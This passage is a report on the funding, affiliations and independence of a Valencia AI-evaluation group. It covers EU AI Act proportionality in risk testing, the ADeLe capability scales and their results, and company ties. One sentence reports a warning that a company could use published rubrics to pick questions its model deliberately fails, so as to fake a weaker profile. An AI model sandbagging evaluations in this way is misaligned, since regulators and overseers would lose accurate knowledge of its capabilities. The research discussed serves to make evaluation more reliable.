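One strand was HUMAINT, a JRC project on how AI affects human behaviour. Fernando Martínez-Plumed's expert contract, recorded in the 2019 acknowledgement, was for this project. Another strand was AI Watch, the Commission's service for monitoring AI in Europe. AI Watch's *Universitat Politècnica de Valencia* describes UPV as its partner in developing the AI Collaboratory, a shared collection of AI evaluation results. The Collaboratory was meant to gather results from benchmarks and competitions and link them to data on research activity, jobs and skills, so that policymakers could examine how technical progress might affect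 society. AI Watch mentions no payment to UPV, so the partnership cannot be classed as a contract or a grant.

A 2021 journal article on AI and occupations illustrates the kind of link the Collaboratory was meant to make. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo wrote it with Songül Tolan, Emilia Gómez of the JRC and others. They connected tasks at work to AI benchmarks through the cognitive abilities that both require, applying the group's emphasis on abilities to a question the Commission cared about.

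The editors of TAILOR's roadmap consulted an AI Watch index and planned to align their recommendations with AI Watch's work. VRAIN belonged to TAILOR while some VRAIN researchers were helping AI Watch collect evidence.

### How much testing a regulator can require

The Commission became a regulator of advanced AI in August 2025, when the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply. Companies with the most advanced models must now test them for systemic risks, such as helping with cyberattacks on a large scale. EU law also requires the Commission to act proportionately, so it is unclear how much testing it can demand.

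*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026), published in *Science*, proposes a way to answer that question. The article grew out of workshops that the EU AI Office, which applies the Act's rules on these models, held with outside evaluators. Nine of its 22 authors list the AI Office as an affiliation, and two more work at the JRC. Hernández-Orallo lists his Valencia and Cambridge affiliations. Wout Schellaert, a co-author of the 2024 *Nature* paper from Valencia, now lists the AI Office.

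They translate three legal requirements into questions about tests:

- **Suitability.** The test must provide enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, specific to that risk and scientifically rigorous. It should also be sensitive to differences between models, which it cannot be if every model passes or every model fails.
- **Necessity.** No other test may be at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes money, computing power and staff time, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model.
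- **Balance.** The burden must not clearly outweigh the value of the information. A regulator can ask for more when a model seems more dangerous, and should consider the size of the company.

More than one test can meet the second requirement. A cheap, rough test and an expensive, thorough one can both be necessary, if no cheaper test provides as much information as either. The regulator must then choose between them in the third step. Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three existing methods for testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software.

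| Method | What it tests | Burden | What the result tells a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Finding planted flaws when the model receives the relevant code | Low | Failure is reassuring, but success is only a weak warning |
| BountyBench | A wider range of tasks in conditions closer to those of security experts | Higher, with several systems to set up | Shows where in an attack the model fails |
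| CyberGym | A large and varied set of realistic vulnerabilities | Apparently the highest | Gives the strongest statistical evidence |

They suggest starting with a test that needs few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the model does well or other signs of danger appear. They argue that a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed in the real world.

That step depends on models doing better on simplified tasks, which the 2024 *Nature* paper gives some reason to doubt. The models it tested often failed easy questions and solved harder ones. The two cases differ, since HonestCyberEval simplifies the same kind of task by giving the model more help, whereas the *Nature* researchers ranked questions by how hard people thought they were. Even so, a regulator would need evidence that failure on the simplified test predicts failure on the full one. An assessor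 could help provide it, although Mougan and colleagues do not propose this.

The proposal leaves the hardest measurements to future research. Nobody has established how much information makes a test suitable, or when two different tests count as equally effective. The AI Office can therefore use the proposal to organise its reasons for choosing a test, but it cannot yet calculate which test to demand.

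The *Science* article is more expert advice than funded research. Hernández-Orallo declares no grant for it, and the authors say they write in a personal capacity and do not necessarily represent the Commission. The article has 22 authors, and his contribution cannot be separated from the others'.

### The AI Act's scientific panel

Hernández-Orallo's advisory role became formal in 2026, when the Commission appointed him to the AI Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models, helps it develop methods for evaluating them, and can alert it to systemic risks. The seat gives him a way to influence how the EU tests AI, but it is not a research grant to VRAIN.

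The Act also requires panel members to be independent of AI providers. OpenAI's grant to the Cambridge programme therefore matters more now than it would for an academic with no role in regulation. The AI Office supervises OpenAI's models, among others, although a grant to a university programme is not the same as employment by OpenAI.

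## Who supported the ADeLe capability scales

OpenAI also supported the group's best-known recent result, ADeLe (annotated demand levels). This method rates test questions and AI models on the same 18 scales, so that a user can compare what a task requires with what a model can do. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025, 2026) presented it in a preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, in March 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* under the same title in April 2026. Seven of the *Nature* version's 26 authors list VRAIN as an affiliation, including Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and the first author, Lexin Zhou.

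### How the scales work

First, a rater gives each question a level from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high) on every scale. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two are atypicality and volume. Atypicality measures how unusual a question is, which matters because a model may have memorised a common one. Volume is how long a competent person would need to answer, which matters because ten easy sums leave more room for error than one, though they need no more mathematical ability. A separate figure measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

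A rubric describes each level and gives three examples. The levels are supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, and so on. The researchers have not yet calibrated these proportions against real populations.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the questions. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so the full set of 289,944 ratings would have taken them about 2,900 to 5,800 hours.

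To build a model's profile, the researchers run the model on all the questions and look at one scale at a time. At each level of that scale, they keep only the questions that make no higher demand on any other scale, so that a failure is more likely to reflect the ability that scale measures. They then fit a curve to the success rates and use the area under it as the model's ability score, as in the group's earlier work on generality. This score is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

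Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 questions, of which it answered 62% correctly. If a tester repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would remain 4.3.

In the last step, the researchers train an assessor for each model. The assessor here is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It uses a question's 19 ratings to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly.

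### One model on four tests

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its abilities are 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires only 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, respectively. The model should therefore do well on GSM8K, and it scores 90.5%.

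A typical question from OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems, has demand levels of around 4 and sometimes 5. The model scores 13.3% on this set, well below half, probably because each ability estimate assumes that the other demands are lower, whereas these problems have several high demands at once.

The profiles also explain why the model scores lower on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, than on OlymMATH Easy (59.1% versus 61.8%), although GPQA demands less reasoning. GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge, so a low score may reflect missing knowledge more than poor reasoning. If the model's quantitative ability fell from 4.5 to 3, its GSM8K score should hardly change, but a fall to 1 would lower it sharply.

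The researchers examined 20 benchmarks and found none that measured what its makers claimed without also measuring much else. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, mostly measured whether a model could sort through the information supplied.

### What "90% accuracy" means

In the main experiment, 15 language models (six from OpenAI, five from Meta and four from DeepSeek) answered 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in the 20 benchmarks. The researchers compared their assessor with two others that worked from the question's text. One used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and the other was a small Llama model that they trained for the purpose.

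They scored the assessors mainly by AUROC, the probability that an assessor gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect assessor 1. The averages below give more weight to the stronger models.

| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
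| From unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, ADeLe distinguished successes from failures only as well as the trained Llama did, but its probabilities were more accurate. On unfamiliar tasks, it was also better at distinguishing successes from failures. ADeLe took about four seconds per model to train on a laptop processor, while Llama took roughly 300 hours on a graphics card.

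That advantage almost disappeared for the strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1. On unfamiliar benchmarks, ADeLe scored 0.71 for o1, and the trained Llama scored 0.70. The researchers blame a shortage of very hard questions. This is a serious limit in late 2026, because leading models are far stronger than o1.

The 90% figure comes from UPV's publicity. In the AlphaGalileo press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, Martínez-Plumed says the method can predict "with around 90% accuracy" whether a model will solve a new task. He does not specify which models or tasks. Accuracy is also a different measure from AUROC, and it is easier to score well on when a model rarely fails. Since o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, predicting success every time would have been 84% accurate.

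### Eleven kinds of support

The preprint's acknowledgement is about as long as the 2019 one but does not assign support to individual authors. It lists grant names and numbers without amounts or purposes, so the last column below is partly inferred.

| Support | Kind | What it probably paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish government and EU regional funds: SFERA | Project grant | Valencian researchers' time |
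| Spanish government: a Knowledge Generation Projects grant | Project grant | Unknown |
| Valencian government: FASSLOW | Project grant | Valencian researchers' time |
| Valencian government: CLUSTERIA | Grant, perhaps for equipment | Computing, to judge by the name |
| TAILOR | Network grant | Early work at most |
| EU chips programme: NexTArc | Project grant | A co-author's time in Madrid |
| ENIA-UPV chair in AI and sustainable development | University chair | Unknown |
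| Microsoft: Accelerating Foundation Models Research | Company programme | Use of AI models |
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving: Long-Term Future Scholarship | Scholarship | One person's study or research |
| OpenAI | Access to models | Not money; purpose unclear |
| DeepSeek and Meta | Model weights | Not money; let the team run the models |

Based on their reference numbers, the Spanish and Valencian grants appear to date from calls between 2021 and 2023. They probably provided the steady funding that kept the Valencian researchers employed, but none of their names refers to AI evaluation.

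TAILOR could have supported work on the scales, but not the main experiment. The network ended in August 2024, and the researchers chose from benchmarks available up to 26 December and tested a version of o1 from that month.

The chips grant appears to have been co-author Manuel Cebrian's, since the letters "CAR" after its name match the Centre for Automation and Robotics in Madrid, where he worked. The Knowledge Generation grant may also have been his, because the acknowledgement lists it next to the chips grant and apart from the Valencian entries.

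Microsoft's grant probably paid for the team's use of OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. GPT-4o's ratings alone required hundreds of thousands of queries. The purpose of OpenAI's "research access" is unclear, since the *Nature* article describes every OpenAI model in the study as available through Azure's public service. Perhaps the team used the access for preliminary tests.

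The scholarship's holder is not named. The method now covers only capabilities, and Open Philanthropy's interest in safety fits one possible extension better than this present form. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a secondary author of the paper recommends adding scales for propensities, or what a model tends to do. The author argues that these scales could help test whether models are aligned with human aims and under human control, and admits to being "likely somewhat biased" about the method.

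The partners also credit the study differently. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes it as led by Cambridge. Microsoft's *ADeLe* credits it to Microsoft researchers working with Princeton and UPV. Both accounts are plausible because the team's affiliations are so mixed. Zhou, for example, lists Princeton, Cambridge, Microsoft and VRAIN.

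### The companies' stake in the results

All three companies whose models the team tested helped the team in some way. Help from DeepSeek and Meta creates little conflict of interest, because both companies release the weights of these models publicly and the team could have used them without help.

Microsoft and OpenAI matter more than the other supporters. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and sells access to its models. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* credits the company's grant programme, so the programme supported a project that included Microsoft's own staff. Four authors list Microsoft Research Asia as an affiliation. One of them, Xing Xie, is among the three corresponding authors named in the article's supplementary information. Three of the four, including Zhou, were among the five people who checked GPT-4o's ratings.

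OpenAI's ties to Hernández-Orallo beyond this paper include its grant to the Cambridge programme on predictable AI and his work on red-teaming GPT-4, or probing the model for dangerous or faulty behaviour. The preprint mentions only access to models, though the Cambridge grant may have come later.

The most obvious risk of such ties is bias towards OpenAI's models. o1 had the highest abilities overall, but the choice of models favoured it. The team compared the full o1 with small DeepSeek models distilled from the company's much larger R1, and left out R1 itself, so the results should not be read as a ranking of companies. However, the team ran o1 at its "low" reasoning setting, an unlikely choice if they had wanted to favour it.

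The method's heavy reliance on GPT-4o is a subtler problem. GPT-4o rated the questions, screened out faulty ones, helped grade the answers and was one of the models tested. The second grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came from Anthropic, a company outside the study. The team removed about 12% of the questions because the two graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answers. This probably made GPT-4o's answers to the remaining questions unusually easy to grade, and may help explain why it was the most predictable model for all three assessors. Convenience could explain this design as easily as OpenAI's support could.

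### How far the safeguards go

The strongest safeguard against dependence on GPT-4o's ratings is that the team repeated the rating with DeepSeek-V3, another company's model. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the human consensus was 0.83, against 0.86 for GPT-4o, and the predictions were about as good. The preprint's list of contents doesn't include this test, so the team seems to have added it before publication in *Nature*, possibly at the reviewers' request. The team still used GPT-4o for screening and grading, but checked 100 graded answers by hand and found 98 correctly marked.

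The team has also published its rubrics, code and results for individual questions, so sceptics can repeat the analysis without the companies' help. *Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, uses 16 of the 18 scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, again with GPT-4o as the rater. This shows that the rubrics are usable, but it does not independently check the original findings.

Zhou and colleagues warn that a dishonest company could use the published rubrics to choose which questions its model should deliberately fail, and so fake a believable profile of a weaker system.

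The main benefit of having many funders is that the Valencian researchers probably did not depend on a company for their salaries. It helps less with access to models, because Spanish or EU grants pay for that only if the researchers choose to spend them on it. In this case the researchers could have bought the same access, so OpenAI had little power to stop the study.

Together, these safeguards make it unlikely that company support distorted the central finding that demand ratings can predict success. They offer less protection against bias in the choice of models and questions, which would be harder to detect because peer reviewers cannot tell which models a team with different partners would have chosen.

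Microsoft could also benefit from undistorted results. The authors suggest using the method to send each query to the most suitable model, taking cost into account. That would be valuable to a company that sells access to many models, even if the profiles exposed those models' weaknesses.

### Related projects

DARPA, the US defence research agency, probably supported one of ADeLe's predecessors. It backed RECoG-AI, a Cambridge project on measuring the cognitive abilities of AI systems. In 2023 Burden, Cheke, Hernández-Orallo and others published a method for inferring a system's abilities from its results, apparently as part of this project. The method covered narrower abilities than ADeLe does, such as navigation and vision, and needed experts to design the models and label the test items. ADeLe's main practical advance was to have a language model do the labelling.

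Two funders of ADeLe also support related projects. Open Philanthropy funds the data-science project at Cambridge, whose three leaders all co-wrote the ADeLe paper. Microsoft Research Asia is a partner in AgentGuard, a new project that Hernández-Orallo has announced without stating its budget or aims. He visited Xie at Microsoft Research Asia in July 2024, eight months before the ADeLe preprint, as part of the Microsoft grant programme.

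Hernández-Orallo also runs the International Programme on AI Evaluation, which covers capabilities and safety. He names no funder for it, so its funding cannot be attributed to any of the organisations above.

Hernández-Orallo declared no grant for his latest test, described in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026). He returns to the letter series he devised in the 1990s and tries to write questions too hard for any current model. He is the sole author, with affiliations in Cambridge and Valencia. He thanks Jan Arne Telle for comments and Neus Minaya-Collado, his co-author on the 1998 test, for help with computing.

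The test-taker must continue a sequence that follows a hidden rule. One example is H, H, L, B, B, C, the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols in order. The difficulty, in bits, is

Kt = min [c(p | x) + log₂ τ], taken over every hint p that lets a small reference model continue the sequence x correctly

Here c is the information in the hint, given the visible sequence, and τ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the reference model processes. A sequence is hard if even the best hint is long or the model needs many steps to use it.

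Across 12 language models, success fell as this measure rose, with a correlation of −0.79. On the hardest sequences, even the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had less than a one-in-three chance of success according to the fitted curve. However, only 51 sequences passed every check with the best reference model, so there were few questions at that level.

Hernández-Orallo kept costs low by using reference models that fit on a modest graphics card, but he relied on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to compose the sequences, verify them and grade the answers. Gemini 3.6 Flash was also one of the 12 models tested.
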